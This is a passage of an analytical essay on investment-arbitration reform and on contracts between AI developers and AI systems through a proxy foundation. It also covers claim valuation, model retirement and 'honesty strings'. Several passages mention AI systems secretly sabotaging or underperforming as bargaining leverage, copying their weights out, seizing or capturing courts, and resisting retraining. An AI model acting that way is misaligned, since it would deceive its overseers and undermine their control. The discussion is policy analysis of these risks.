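In July 2026 the commission adopted 11 supplementary rules on matters such as evidence, security for costs and outside funding. ICLRC, a Russian research center that attends the talks as an observer, judges in *Notes from UNCITRAL* (2026) that most of them strengthen the position of states. The commission also completed the statute of an advisory center that will help states, mainly poorer ones, prevent and defend against claims. It sent the statute to the UN General Assembly without settling whether Bangkok or Rabat would host the center.

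The court itself is still a draft. In September 2025 the working group split it into two statutes, one for a first-instance tribunal and one for an appellate tribunal, so that a state could join either. The split helps accommodate the two camps that *Control mechanisms in multilateral investment tribunals* describes. The EU favors a court with both tiers, while China, Morocco and others favor a standing appeal body above ordinary arbitration.

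UNCITRAL's *Draft statute of a permanent tribunal for international investment disputes* (2025) sets out how a judge would reach the bench and then receive a case (most of the numbers are provisional):

1. Each member state nominates up to two candidates, who can come from any country. The members may also hold an open call.
2. A screening committee of seven senior judges, lawyers and academics checks the candidates' qualifications and publishes a list of those who pass.
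3. The members elect judges from that list by secret ballot. A winner needs two-thirds of the votes cast and must lead the other candidates from the same region.
4. Judges serve nine years and cannot serve again. Half of the first group, drawn by lot, serve only six, which staggers later elections.
5. The court's president and vice-president assign each case at random to a panel of three. They replace any judge who comes from the respondent state or the investor's home state, or move the case to another panel.

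UNCITRAL's *Draft statute of a permanent appellate tribunal for international investment disputes* (2025) would give the loser 120 days to appeal to a panel of three judges. The panel could correct any error of law, a manifest error of fact, or the kinds of defect that justify annulment at ICSID. Unlike an ICSID committee, it could also rewrite the award.

Even this court might not have prevented the TV Nova contradiction. The draft allows one panel to hear similar disputes, but Lauder relied on the Czech Republic's treaty with the United States and CME on its treaty with the Netherlands. If the United States had not joined the court, Lauder's claim would probably still have gone to arbitrators. Consistency therefore depends on which states join and which treaties they put under the court.

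### What states still dispute

The working group's March 2026 session left most of the important questions open, according to UNCITRAL's *Report of Working Group III (Investor-State Dispute Settlement Reform)* (2026). A government can take part in the talks without committing to join the court or even wanting one. The official report rarely identifies which state took which position, but ICLRC's *Progress of ISDS Reform* (2026) names many of them. A dash in the table means that ICLRC gives no position.

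| | Disputes the court should hear | When it should replace other forums | Ratifications needed to open |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Those under treaties, contracts and domestic laws | Automatically if both states list the treaty, unless they opt out | 15–20 |
| United States | None between two states | Never by silence; parties should keep a choice of forums | 60 or more |
| China | — | Only if both states expressly agree | — |
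| Japan | Only or mainly those under treaties | Never by silence; parties should keep a choice of forums | — |
| India | Only or mainly those under treaties | Only if both states expressly agree | — |
| Nigeria | — | Only if both states expressly agree | 15–20 |
| Brazil | Those under treaties, contracts and domestic laws, and some between states | — | — |

Developing states disagree about the court, often because of how each already deals with investors. Brazil's investment treaties let only the two governments bring claims, so a court for investors' claims alone would be of little use to it. Ecuador has committed to regulating its relations with investors by contract and wants the court to hear contract disputes.

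The number of ratifications required matters because the first members will choose the first judges. If the court needed only 20 ratifications, the EU's 27 states could open it by themselves. If 30 states joined, EU states would have 90 percent of the votes and could elect every judge. If 60 joined, they would have 45 percent, enough to block a candidate but not to elect one. The United States and Russia are right that a low threshold could give one region control, but a high threshold also suits a government that does not want the court to open.

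The working group plans to finish both statutes in March 2027, for the commission to consider that summer. ICLRC thinks this may be too ambitious. Viet Nam News' *Việt Nam hosts UNCITRAL Working Group III intersessional meeting for first time* (2026) reports that nearly 250 participants attended an informal meeting in Vietnam in September 2026. The group had agreed to take no decisions at such meetings.

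### Judges chosen only by states

A judge with a salary and a single term has no reason to please the law firms that choose arbitrators. A standing court would therefore remove the incentive that critics see behind party-appointed arbitrators' dissents. Van Harten also suspected that arbitrators had an incentive to keep investors filing claims, which a standing court would weaken.

That second incentive could return for the court as a whole. In March the working group agreed that fees from the disputing parties should become the court's main income, so a court with few cases would be short of money. Some delegates suggested keeping these fees separate from the pay of the judges who hear the case. This would protect individual judges from the incentive, but the court would still depend on new cases for most of its income.

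The main objection to a standing court is that claimants would lose their say in who decides their case. Aceris Law, which represents parties in arbitration, warns that such a court could concentrate power in a small group of state-appointed judges. Both parties would lose the right to appoint, but a respondent state that belongs to the court would still have a vote in electing its judges, while an investor would have none.

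How much this matters depends on how the bench as a whole is divided. Suppose 12 of 15 judges would side with the state in a close case. A panel of three drawn by lot would then have a majority for the state 92 percent of the time. If each side instead appointed one sympathetic arbitrator and only the chair were drawn by lot from the same bench, the state would have a majority 80 percent of the time. If the bench were evenly divided, the state would have the same chance under both methods.

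Defenders of the court reply that many member states are also home states and want a fair hearing for their own companies abroad, so they have a reason not to elect judges who always favor respondents. This incentive helps investors from Germany or Japan more than those from a country that has few companies abroad and faces many claims.

The screening committee would keep out unqualified candidates. But member states would write the rules for appointing the committee, and a well-qualified judge can still favor states.

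Single terms are the best protection, because no government could reward a judge with a second one. However, a judge who leaves the court at 58 might still hope for a seat on another international court, and governments control those seats too. Random assignment prevents either side from choosing a friendly panel, but it doesn't correct a bench that leans one way. These safeguards protect judges from pressure better than they protect claimants from a bench elected only by governments.

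States would also keep some control over the law. Under the draft, a joint interpretation by the member states binds the panel, and the text does not require it to be issued before a case begins. In 2001, while investors' claims under their trade agreement were pending, the United States, Canada and Mexico issued a joint interpretation that narrowed the agreement's promise of fair treatment.

### How one government stopped the WTO's Appellate Body

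The World Trade Organization's Appellate Body heard appeals in trade disputes between governments. It had seven members and needed three to hear a case, and any WTO government could block an appointment. In 2016 the United States blocked the reappointment of one member over rulings it disliked, and from 2017 it blocked every new appointment. It complained that the body exceeded its powers, missed deadlines and let members finish cases after their terms had expired.

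In December 2019 the WTO's Appellate Body fell below three members and could no longer hear new appeals. A ruling does not take effect while an appeal is pending, so a government that loses can block the ruling by appealing to a body with no members. The EU, China and others have agreed on a substitute appeal process among themselves, but the United States has not joined. Trade β Blog's *TIMELINE* (2026) was still covering talks on WTO reform in September 2026.

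One government could not stop the proposed investment court in this way, because the court's members would elect judges by vote, but a determined minority could. In a court with 50 members, 17 could defeat any candidate if all voted. When members cannot reach consensus, the draft requires a four-fifths majority for other decisions, including the budget, so 11 could block the budget. If elections stopped completely, half of the first judges would leave after six years and the rest after nine, except to finish their pending cases.

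The draft also repeats the WTO's weakness on appeals. An award stops being final and enforceable once the registrar registers an appeal. If the appellate tribunal had no judges left, a losing state could appeal and put off payment indefinitely. The statute could prevent this by making the award final if no appellate panel took up the case within, say, six months.

### Enforcing judgments in states that have not joined

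Member states would have to enforce the court's decisions as if they were final judgments of their own courts, much as they do ICSID awards. In March 2026 the working group deleted a clause that would have let national courts refuse enforcement on listed grounds. The duty would probably cover only sums of money, as at ICSID. Several delegates also wanted to preserve state immunity from execution.

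A treaty cannot impose this duty on states that have not joined. In those states, a winning party would have to rely on the New York Convention, which applies only to arbitral awards. The draft said that courts in non-member states "shall" treat the standing court's decisions as awards, but delegates softened the wording because they could not require this.

The New York Convention offers some support for enforcing a standing court's decisions as arbitral awards, since it covers awards by "permanent arbitral bodies to which the parties have submitted". In 1989 an American appeals court applied it to the Iran–United States Claims Tribunal, a standing body that the two governments had set up by agreement, though an English judge had declined to do so in 1985. Opponents of using the convention this way argue that a court is not performing arbitration if states elect its judges and help to fund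 it.

To help winners enforce the court's decisions in non-member states, some delegates suggested that the statute should treat consent to the court as a written agreement to arbitrate under the New York Convention. A judge in a non-member state could still refuse enforcement on any of the convention's seven grounds. This would be a serious problem for an investor if the host state kept most of its foreign assets in the United States and the United States did not join the court.

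The ICSID Convention forbids appeals from ICSID awards, so states that want them would have to modify the convention among themselves. ICSID members outside that agreement might then refuse to enforce an award that the appellate tribunal had rewritten, on the ground that it was no longer an ICSID award.

### What a claimant without a vote can expect

A standing court could at least hear claimants who have no forum now. South Africa has proposed letting affected people and communities bring claims against investors. Jarrett (2021), in *A New Frontier in International Investment Law*, gives the example of a farmer whose crops die after a mine pollutes his stream, and concludes that the EU's court could hear such a case. But few farmers would reach the court, so Jarrett would rely mainly on compulsory insurance. Neither the farmer nor the investor would choose the judges.

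| Design | What it offers a claimant with no vote | What it leaves to others |
|---|---|---|
| Appointed tribunal | One seat, and a say in choosing the chair | Legal errors usually stand |
| EU–Canada court | A random panel with an outsider as chair, and an appeal | Two governments appoint and reappoint every judge |
| UNCITRAL's draft court | A random panel of judges on single terms, and an appeal if the treaty provides one | Member states elect every judge and can issue binding interpretations |
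| Appeal body above arbitration | One seat at the first hearing, and correction of legal errors | Judges elected by states have the last word |

An appeal body above arbitration may be the best of these options for an investor, because the investor still appoints an arbitrator and its home state may vote on the appellate judges. An AI party would be in a weaker position, since no member state would vote with the AI's interests in mind and some might be defending claims brought by its proxy. The AI would do better with an appointed tribunal unless the court's statute gave claimants a share in choosing the judges.

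The screening committee would be the easiest place to provide that share. If proxies for AI parties held three of its seven seats and a candidate needed five votes to pass, those proxies could keep out judges they distrusted. They could also block every candidate, as the United States did at the WTO, so an outside authority would need the power to fill any seat on the court that stayed empty too long.

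## Drafting and pricing an arbitration agreement for an AI party

A developer and a proxy for an AI system could set up an appointed tribunal now with a single contract, whereas a standing court would need a treaty. Suppose a Californian developer asks an AI system to spend two years looking for security flaws in the company's code. In return, the developer promises $10 million for a purpose the system chooses, such as recording endangered languages. The money is due if an independent audit finds that the system reported every serious flaw it discovered.

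| Clause | Draft term |
|---|---|
| Parties | The developer and a Dutch foundation acting as proxy |
| Scope | All disputes about this contract, including its validity and the conduct of the audit |
| Seat | London, with English law governing the arbitration clause |
| Appointing authority | The London Court of International Arbitration appoints three people from a list after each side strikes names; the PCA is the backup |
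| Evidence | The audit binds both sides unless it is clearly wrong or fraudulent; an outside custodian keeps copies of the logs |
| Remedy | $10 million to the foundation, plus 10 percent interest a year if late |
| Notice | By courier and email to named officers, with 30 days to reply |

### Who signs

If the AI system signed for itself and won an award, the developer could resist paying. The New York Convention covers disputes "between persons, whether physical or legal", in the text reprinted by the Centre for International Law, so a court could decide that the convention does not apply. If the court applied it, the developer could plead incapacity under Article V(1)(a), which ICCA reads as "lacking the power to contract". Judges usually test capacity by the law of a person's domicile or a company's place of incorporation, and an AI system has neither. Whichever law the court chose would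 probably treat the AI as property, since Alexander and colleagues found no legal system that has ruled otherwise.

The developer could promise never to plead incapacity, and courts often refuse to hear an objection that a party held back during the arbitration. But a judge could still question whether the convention covers the award, and could raise arbitrability even if neither party did.

Non-arbitrability is the weaker objection. Courts reserve matters such as divorce, wills and bankruptcy for themselves, but ICCA reports few refusals on this ground and says the reserved matter must be a material part of the claim. Arbitrators routinely decide contract claims such as a demand for $10 million. But the tribunal would first have to decide whether an AI system can own a right, and a court might treat that as a question of legal status that only judges can decide.

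A foundation avoids these objections because it can sign, sue and ask a court for enforcement in its own name. It should give the developer something in return, such as arranging the audit for a fee, because the United States applies the convention only to commercial relationships and a promise of a gift might not qualify. The foundation should also be independent of the developer. ICCA describes a Russian court that refused to enforce an award over loans within one corporate group because it thought the dispute was staged.

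The foundation is Dutch because American law excludes agreements between two American parties from the New York Convention unless the deal has some reasonable connection abroad. A Delaware foundation could still use domestic arbitration law in California, but it would have a harder time enforcing an award if the developer moved its money overseas.

### Proposals for AI capacity

Some scholars would let AI systems sign arbitration agreements. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) treats personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that the law can divide. An AI system could have the power to contract without the right to vote, and nobody would have to settle whether it is conscious. The paper compares this to maritime law, under which a court can seize and sell a ship when its owner is out of reach. Its scheme requires an AI system to be "addressable",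 meaning others can identify it, communicate with it and hold it to its obligations.

That is hard to achieve with software that anyone can copy. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two copies of Claude, one told to book a flight to Istanbul and the other told the flight should go to Copenhagen. They share weights, but it is hard to say whether they are partners or rivals.

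*The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) discusses a narrower status, "legal actorship without legal personhood", which would let an AI agent make contracts for a human without any right to the proceeds. This would suit an agent that buys office supplies, but not the AI system here, which works in return for a say over where the money goes.

None of these proposals would get an award enforced today. But even if a foundation signs, the contract has to define which copies' conduct the auditor examines. If a thousand copies search the code and one conceals a flaw, the developer will say that the system broke the deal. The contract should therefore cover only copies that run on the agreed weights and instructions. Otherwise the developer could avoid paying by writing a prompt that induces one copy to cheat.

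### The American Arbitration Association's framework

*Identity, Trust, and the Legal Foundations of Agentic Commerce* (Fisher and McCormack, 2026) proposes a framework for transactions and disputes involving AI agents. It calls for four layers of proof, on the theory that several imperfect checks are hard to defeat together. David Fisher runs the technology company Integra Ledger, and Bridget McCormack was then chief executive of the American Arbitration Association. The questions in the table follow the association's *The Missing Layer in AI-Driven Commerce*.

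| Layer | Question | Answer for this promise |
|---|---|---|
| Human identity | Who is ultimately behind the action? | The officers and trustees who sign |
| Entity attestation | For whom do they act? | The developer and the foundation |
| Agreement integrity | What did the parties agree, and under which law? | The signed contract |
| Agent authorization | What authority does the agent have? | None, because the system signs nothing |

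Arbitration institutions would extend their existing rules to agents instead of writing new ones. Otherwise, according to the American Arbitration Association's *When AI Agents Transact, What Happens Next?*, courts will apply doctrines not designed for autonomous agents, with costly and unpredictable results.

The framework helps people hold a company to what its agent agreed to, but gives the agent no claim against the company, because Fisher and McCormack start from the position that an agent has "no independent legal existence".

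The American Arbitration Association and Integra Ledger turned part of the framework into an open standard in June 2026. The association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol* explains that software computes a cryptographic fingerprint of the exact terms and records it with the payment. Each side keeps a copy of the terms and can later prove which version applied. The association cautions that this does not make the agreement enforceable, and its *Who Governs Contracts Between AI Agents?* adds that it does not correct a model's mistakes or show that an agent had authority.

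The protocol fits an ordinary purchase better than this promise, because here the payment comes last and may never be made. The developer could solve this by paying the foundation a small fee at signing and recording the fingerprint with that payment.

### Scope, seat and appointments

Article II of the New York Convention covers agreements to arbitrate disputes arising from a "defined legal relationship". A clause covering every future dispute between a developer and its AI systems would probably be too broad to qualify. Limiting the clause to a single contract makes it more likely to qualify, but disputes over promises outside that contract would then need a separate arbitration agreement.

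The clause should also give the tribunal, and not only the auditor, power to decide. ICCA points out that the convention does not cover expert determination, so the foundation could not have a foreign court enforce an auditor's report as an award.

A London seat means that English courts, which neither the developer nor its government controls, would hear any application to set the award aside. But the foundation would have to seek enforcement of a foreign award in California, and contested foreign awards fail more often in American courts than contested domestic ones do. The developer should therefore agree in advance to the jurisdiction of the Californian courts.

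Specifying which law governs the arbitration clause takes one line and can determine whether an award is enforced. In a dispute between the Lebanese company Kabab-Ji and the Kuwaiti company Kout Food Group, the contract was governed by English law and provided for arbitration seated in Paris, but it did not specify which law governed the arbitration clause. The UK Supreme Court applied English law to the clause and refused to enforce the award, while France's highest court applied French law and upheld it.

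If an institution appoints all three arbitrators, the foundation cannot choose a sympathetic one, but nor can the developer, which has more money and experience to choose well. The institution may still hope for more of the developer's business, so letting both sides strike names is worth the extra weeks. The backup matters because a dispute could arise years after signing.

### Evidence, remedy and notice

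The developer would control the logs, the model and access to both. An outside custodian should therefore receive copies of the logs as the work goes on, and the tribunal should presume that any missing logs would have helped the foundation. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes signed records of each governed act for similar reasons. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) suggests that, before signing, the parties list every assumption they cannot prove, who answers for it and what happens if it fails. One such assumption here is that the developer gives the auditor the right model, and the developer should have to pay if it does not.

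Making the audit binding would shorten the case but give the auditor great power, so both sides should choose the auditor together.

The developer will want to keep its security flaws secret, but the tribunal cannot safely rely on evidence that the other side never saw. The tribunal must also be consistent about the evidence it requires. In a 1992 case, a tribunal's chairman advised the American company Avco that it could submit summaries instead of its invoices. The tribunal, under a new chairman, then rejected the claim for lack of supporting evidence, and an American appeals court refused to enforce the award. Arbitrators who accept a summary of the logs should not later reject the claim because the raw files are missing.

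A fixed sum leaves the tribunal little to decide once it finds that the audit succeeded. It also prevents the developer from arguing that an AI system suffered no measurable loss. Interest on late payment has to be reasonable, since a German court refused to enforce a penalty of 0.5 percent a day, or about 180 percent a year. The developer and the foundation should approve the payment's chosen purpose when they sign, because a court could refuse on public-policy grounds to enforce a payment for something illegal.

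Automated notice risks making an award unenforceable. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal refused to enforce three awards over bitcoin loans made on an online platform, where a default automatically started an arbitration and the borrower had seven days to ask by email to defend the case. The court found that the borrower had not received notice of the arbitrations. Sending notice by courier and allowing thirty days to respond would slow the case slightly but remove an easy objection to enforcement. The agreement should also require the developer to warn the foundation before retiring or retraining the system, while it can still give evidence.

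### What the promise is worth

Suppose the audit succeeds, the developer refuses to pay and the foundation files a claim. The claim's value on the due date is the $10 million multiplied by all the factors in the table. The last column shows the claim's value if only the factor in that row rose to 100 percent.

| Factor | Figure | Basis | Value at 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tribunal admits the claim | 84% | ICSID, 2025 | $1.02 million |
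| Foundation wins, if admitted | 63% | ICSID, 2025 | $1.35 million |
| Share of the sum awarded, if it wins | 31% | ICSID, 2025 and since 1972 | $2.75 million |
| Award survives review | 95% | ICSID awards to 2025 | $0.90 million |
| Foundation collects | 80% | Assumption | $1.07 million |
| Four-year delay, discounted at 10% a year | 68% | Assumption | $1.25 million |

With all six factors, the claim is worth about $850,000. According to ICSID, tribunals in 2025 declined jurisdiction in 11 percent of decided cases, dismissed 5 percent as manifestly without merit, and admitted the other 84 percent. Investors won at least part of their case in 53 percent of all decided cases, or 63 percent of those admitted. The third factor is low because about a quarter of these investors received no damages. The midpoints of ICSID's long-run ranges suggest that the rest received about 41 percent of what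 they claimed.

Because the factors multiply, improving the lowest one helps most. A fixed sum raises the share awarded to 100 percent and the claim's value to $2.75 million. Adding 10 percent interest cancels the cost of delay and raises the claim's value to $4.03 million.

In that improved contract, the signature is the largest risk. If the AI system signed for itself and had only a 10 percent chance of getting the claim admitted, the value would fall to $480,000. Halving the chance of collection would reduce the value to $2.01 million. Using the 73 percent success rate for contested foreign awards in American courts, instead of ICSID's 95 percent, would reduce it only to $3.10 million.

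The foundation would still have almost nothing to gain from filing if it had to pay half the $8 million cost of an average investment case. A dispute over one audit would probably cost far less, but the contract should still limit the hearing to a few days and require the developer to advance the fees.

By refusing to pay, the developer would exchange a $10 million debt for an expected cost of about $4 million, plus legal fees and damage to its reputation. Escrow or collateral could guarantee collection, but the expected payment would still be only $5.04 million. As with the mine, the forum might compensate the claimant without deterring the breach.

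### Why investor figures are not forecasts

These percentages cover only disputes that investors filed and the parties did not settle. Investors ask tribunals to judge whether a government treated them fairly and what a business would have earned, while the foundation would ask a tribunal to decide whether an audit succeeded and the money arrived.

The figures also come from different groups of cases. ICSID's 95 percent includes awards that nobody challenged. A developer that fought the claim to the end might be more likely to hide its assets, so the chance of collecting after a contested award could be well below 80 percent. Multiplying the factors gives a sound estimate only if each is the chance of success given what happened at the earlier stages.

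After a successful audit under a well-drafted contract, one might instead assume a 95 percent chance of admission, a 90 percent chance of winning, and a 95 percent chance each of surviving review and collecting the award. The claim would then be worth $7.7 million. All four figures are guesses, but they fit this promise better than ICSID's averages do.

These values also apply only once the developer has refused to pay. If there is a 90 percent chance that the developer pays on time, the promise is worth about $9.4 million on the due date, even if the claim after a refusal is worth $4.03 million. Most of that value comes from the developer's willingness to pay rather than from the tribunal.

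### Leaving disputes to a future AI adjudicator

Four years is a long time in AI development. The developer could instead make its deal directly with the AI system and leave any dispute to a later, more capable AI adjudicator. Supporters argue that AI systems might take power before a court could rule, and that an AI party might trust a future AI more than a human legal system that could soon be obsolete.

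The AI party would have to believe that someone will build a fair adjudicator, that the records will survive until then, and that whoever controls the developer's money will obey its rulings. The developer would have to accept an adjudicator whose values nobody can yet examine. Each side would also worry about the other's influence, since the developer might train the adjudicator to favor developers, and the AI party or its successors might help build it.

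Current law offers little support for a clause appointing an AI adjudicator. If the adjudicator did not exist when the dispute arose, a court could find the clause "incapable of being performed" under Article II of the New York Convention and hear the case itself. In Wolters Kluwer's *Debate*, Ast and Ortolani agree that the convention does not expressly require a human arbitrator. But Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* reports that a Canadian court set aside an award for relying too heavily on AI, so an award made entirely by AI would be even easier to challenge.

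Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 50 percent chance that a fair adjudicator exists within ten years, a 95 percent chance that it decides correctly and a 50 percent chance that the developer obeys the decision. The $10 million claim is then worth about $2.4 million, or about $920,000 after discounting at 10 percent a year for ten years. An AI system that cares little about delay, or expects human courts to lose their power soon, might reasonably prefer the future adjudicator.

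The developer could offer both. The human tribunal would decide whether the developer owes the $10 million, and its award would be final. The developer could separately pledge a further payment if a future adjudicator that both sides trust can establish something the audit could not, such as whether the system knew of flaws it did not report. No court would enforce that pledge today, so the AI party should treat it as a possible bonus and not accept a smaller enforceable sum in exchange.

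## Where the investment model fails for an AI party

Better drafting raised the value of the foundation's claim over the $10 million audit from about $850,000 to about $4 million. However good the drafting, though, humans run every court the foundation could use, and the developer can switch off the AI system during the case. Investors face similar dangers, but they have protections outside the contract that an AI party would mostly lack.

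### Courts that only humans run

Investors rely on judges outside the host state. When Spain refused to pay arbitration awards, its creditors went to American, English and Australian courts, which had no stake in Spanish energy subsidies. An AI party's proxy can also sue outside the developer's country, but the judge will still be human. A comment on *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* compares the AI's position to that of a Palestinian before an Israeli court, or an Israeli before a Palestinian one.

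But humans do not act as one party. A judge in London who orders a Californian developer to pay a Dutch foundation loses nothing, and London earns money from its reputation as a fair place to arbitrate. The developer's rivals might be pleased with the order. Cleo Nardo, who wrote the proposal, expects AI systems to spread their trust among people in several places, including Australia, Britain, China and the EU, for a related reason.

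This answer works well for an ordinary debt, but less well if governments come to see contracts with AI systems as a shared danger. EU states disagree about many things, yet 23 of them agreed to cancel the survival clauses in their treaties with one another. A similar agreement about AI systems could defeat proxies in five countries at once. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* adds that people defend one another's property partly because they fear losing their own next. Few people would feel that fear if an AI system lost its money.

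### No home state

The United States suspended Argentina's trade preferences over unpaid awards and broke off trade talks with Ecuador after Ecuador cancelled Occidental's contract. No government has a similar reason to defend an AI system. Home states also signed investment treaties to protect their own citizens abroad, and no government would have that reason to negotiate a treaty for AI systems.

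A proxy can give an AI party a nationality. If the proxy were a Dutch foundation, the Netherlands could take up its claim against another government, as it could for a Dutch company. Home-state support may also matter less than it seems, since American officials seriously intervened in only about 30 percent of the disputes that Gertz and colleagues studied.

Still, a Dutch minister would have little to gain from a quarrel with the United States over a foundation that records endangered languages at an AI system's request. A small country that wanted to attract such foundations might be more willing to help, but it would have less leverage. Diplomatic protection covers wrongs by states, so it would not help against a developer that refused to pay.

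### Work that an AI system cannot withhold

A mining company that loses one mine can refuse to build another, and other companies may refuse too. An AI system that runs whenever its developer runs it has no such choice. If it refuses to work, the developer can retrain it or use a different model. The system also cannot leave, because leaving would mean copying its weights to another company's computers, which its developer would treat as a serious security breach.

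*Against Coercion* (2026) proposes giving AI systems legal ownership of their weights and the computing resources they need to exist. A system that owned both could move to another host. But the paper raises the question of why a superintelligent system would stay loyal to the arrangement once it had these rights. Part of its answer is that AI systems would want legal protection against one another. A developer would have to rely on that prediction while giving up much of its control over a system it might not trust.

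A more practical reply is that the developer will also want work from later models, which may learn from their training data how it treated earlier ones. This gives the developer a reputation to protect, though it can partly manage that reputation by choosing the data.

AI systems may also be able to withhold effort without refusing to work. Redwood Research lists an end to hidden sabotage among the things a developer might get from an AI in a deal. But secretly withholding effort is a poor bargaining tool. An investor can announce that it will not invest until the government changes its policy, while an AI system that announced it had been underperforming would risk being retrained.

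### Cases that outlast the model

ICSID arbitrations have lasted an average of 47 months from registration to conclusion, and those based on contracts have averaged 40. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists four models that the company retired between June and November 2026.

| Model | Date in the model's name | Retired | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 14, 2025 | June 15, 2026 | 13 |
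| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 14, 2025 | June 15, 2026 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 5, 2025 | August 5, 2026 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 29, 2025 | November 30, 2026 | 14 |

The average ICSID case therefore takes more than three times as long as these models lasted. At that pace, a case registered on the date in Claude Opus 4's name would end in April 2029, nearly three years after the model's retirement. Some older models lasted longer, but even Claude 3 Haiku lasted only 25 months. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a model, which is less than the 90 days that ICSID parties have to form a tribunal before either can ask for outside help.

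A retired model still exists, however, because Anthropic preserves the weights. The company hopes to make past models available again. It has also committed to interviewing models about their retirement, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. As long as the weights survive, a tribunal could order the developer to run the model again, so retirement would cause a delay rather than a permanent loss.

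Some delays cause irreparable harm. If the system wanted its $10 million spent on recording endangered languages, some of the last speakers could die during a four-year case.

If the developer deletes every copy of the system or retrains the only one, damages can fund a purpose the system chose but cannot bring it back. Tribunals can order a party to leave things as they are during a case, and some arbitration institutions can appoint an emergency arbitrator within days, but a party can disobey. In 2009 an ICSID tribunal told Ecuador to stop collecting a disputed levy from the oil company Perenco. Ecuador went on seizing the company's oil and took over its oil fields that July. Compensation like that Perenco later won would do little for a deleted system.

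A copy held by an outside custodian would offer better protection than an order. But developers will be reluctant to hand over such a valuable file, and each extra copy increases the risk of theft.

### Telling a real award from a staged one

A mining company that wins an award can check with its bank that the money has arrived, but an AI system may learn about an award only through text that the developer chooses to show it. In Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs*, Lukas Finnveden points out that humans control AI systems' memories and inputs, and already test their behavior in many made-up scenarios. A system that receives a real offer could reasonably take it for another test.

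If a developer stages 99 fake deals for every real one and the system cannot tell them apart, the system should give any offer a 1 percent chance of being real. A promise of $10 million is then worth $100,000 to it. If the system can spot nine out of ten fakes, a $10 million offer that passes its checks has about a 9 percent chance of being real and is worth about $920,000. The developer would gain far more by ending the fake deals than by making its contracts harder to break.

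Finnveden makes three proposals:

- Developers should not stage fake deals, or lie in situations where they may later need an AI system's trust.
- They should choose an "honesty string", a piece of text that they include only in messages they guarantee to be true, and block outsiders from using it.
- They should compensate AI systems for harm they suffer by helping humans, especially if humans deceived them, and save the weights so that they can pay later.

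The first rule would have excluded part of a well-known experiment on "sleeper agents", models that researchers trained to hide harmful behavior. Finnveden notes that the researchers offered the model something close to a deal and did not follow through even when it confessed.

Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026) turns the proposals into company rules. The developer would log every authorized use of its honesty tags, and a compliance officer would review those uses and report each quarter. The policy makes an exception for models that must withstand any possible input. Developers could train these models to expect false statements inside the tags, then test them with such statements. Forethought also points out that no law protects AI systems from fraud.

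An AI system would still have to believe that the policy was real. Finnveden proposes making the commitments publicly and early, so that later models see years of discussion that would be hard to fake. *A taxonomy of barriers* argues that a system skilled in AI research could judge how hard the evidence would be to fake. Such a system could also ignore the possibility that everything it sees is false, because its choices would not matter in that case. But the post also judges that no information channel of current AI systems is secure against the best methods of deception, so it favors payments that a system can verify soon and that humans cannot take back.

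The proxy solves part of this problem, because a real foundation can check its own bank account and collect the award whatever the system believes. The system's doubts matter earlier, when it has to decide whether the foundation exists and whether the work is worth doing.

### Promises not to seize the courts

All of these arrangements depend on the courts surviving, and Salib and Goldstein concede that neither side can credibly promise not to capture or destroy them. They propose many small bargains like those in their goods game, which together eventually give each side more than the 5,000 it would gain from a successful attack.

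Salib and Goldstein say that if the parties value future gains less than present ones, they will need more trades. This holds only for very patient parties. If the first trade earns each side 3 and every later one is worth 0.1 percent less than the one before, an endless series is worth 3 ÷ 0.001, or 3,000, which is less than the 5,000 prize for attacking. The series is worth more than the prize only if the discount is below 0.06 percent per trade. That limit equals an interest rate of about 24 percent a year for parties that trade every day, but only 0.7 percent for parties that trade once a month. The payoffs are illustrative, but the same problem arises with any figures if the prize for attacking is large enough.

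The investment record gives some reason to doubt that the hope of future trade makes states keep their promises. Venezuela and Spain both expected to need foreign capital for decades, yet they broke or rewrote their bargains when the immediate savings were large. A minister who expects to lose the next election also has little reason to protect trade decades from now. Ecuador and Honduras have returned to ICSID, which suggests that the hope of future trade does pull states back toward keeping promises, though often too late for the investors whose property they took.

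Most of these disputes concern large investments that the owner could not remove, so they are not a fair test of small bargains and provide little evidence about whether states pay their ordinary suppliers. The disputes suggest that an AI party should avoid finishing all its work before the first payment. If the developer paid weekly for the two-year code search, each installment would be about $96,000, and the developer could gain little by defaulting on one. An auditor would have to check the work as it progressed.

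Weekly payments cannot replace a promise to preserve the system's weights for 30 years. If the system has an announced retirement date, they also stop working as that date approaches. Salib and Goldstein note that cooperation emerges in their model only if the number of trades is not fixed in advance, since neither side has future trades to protect in the last one.

Their argument also requires humans to still have something to sell. Even if AI systems were better at every task, they might pay humans to maintain servers to free themselves for more valuable work. Salib and Goldstein accept that such trade could fail, for example if AI systems were short of the energy that humans need to survive.

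Capture can also begin without an attack. A legislature can quickly void every AI contract, and a large developer can help fund the institution that appoints the arbitrators. AI systems could also gain influence over the courts by drafting their decisions, as the American Arbitration Association's system already does in some construction cases. Keeping bargains small would give both sides a reason to leave the courts alone, but neither side should depend on that reason for its survival.

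### Rights without duties

Critics say investment treaties give investors rights at states' expense. *Urbaser v. Argentina* (2016) shows how far a tribunal may go in correcting this. Urbaser, a Spanish company with a stake in a water and sewage concession in Greater Buenos Aires, sued over the concession's collapse. Argentina counterclaimed that the investors had failed to make the investments they promised and had violated residents' human right to water.

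The tribunal agreed to hear the counterclaim because the treaty allowed either side to bring a dispute. It also accepted that companies can have duties under international law, such as a duty not to destroy other people's rights. But it rejected the counterclaim, finding that international law put no duty on the investors to supply water. Ecuador won a counterclaim in 2017, when a tribunal ordered the oil company Burlington to pay it about $42 million, mostly for environmental damage. That counterclaim rested on Ecuador's own law, and Burlington had agreed to let the tribunal decide it.

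The same complaint would apply to a forum where AI parties could sue but nobody could sue them. The contract should therefore list the AI system's obligations and let the developer bring counterclaims against the foundation. But if the system hid a flaw that cost the developer $50 million, and the foundation had not yet received its $10 million, it could pay almost nothing.

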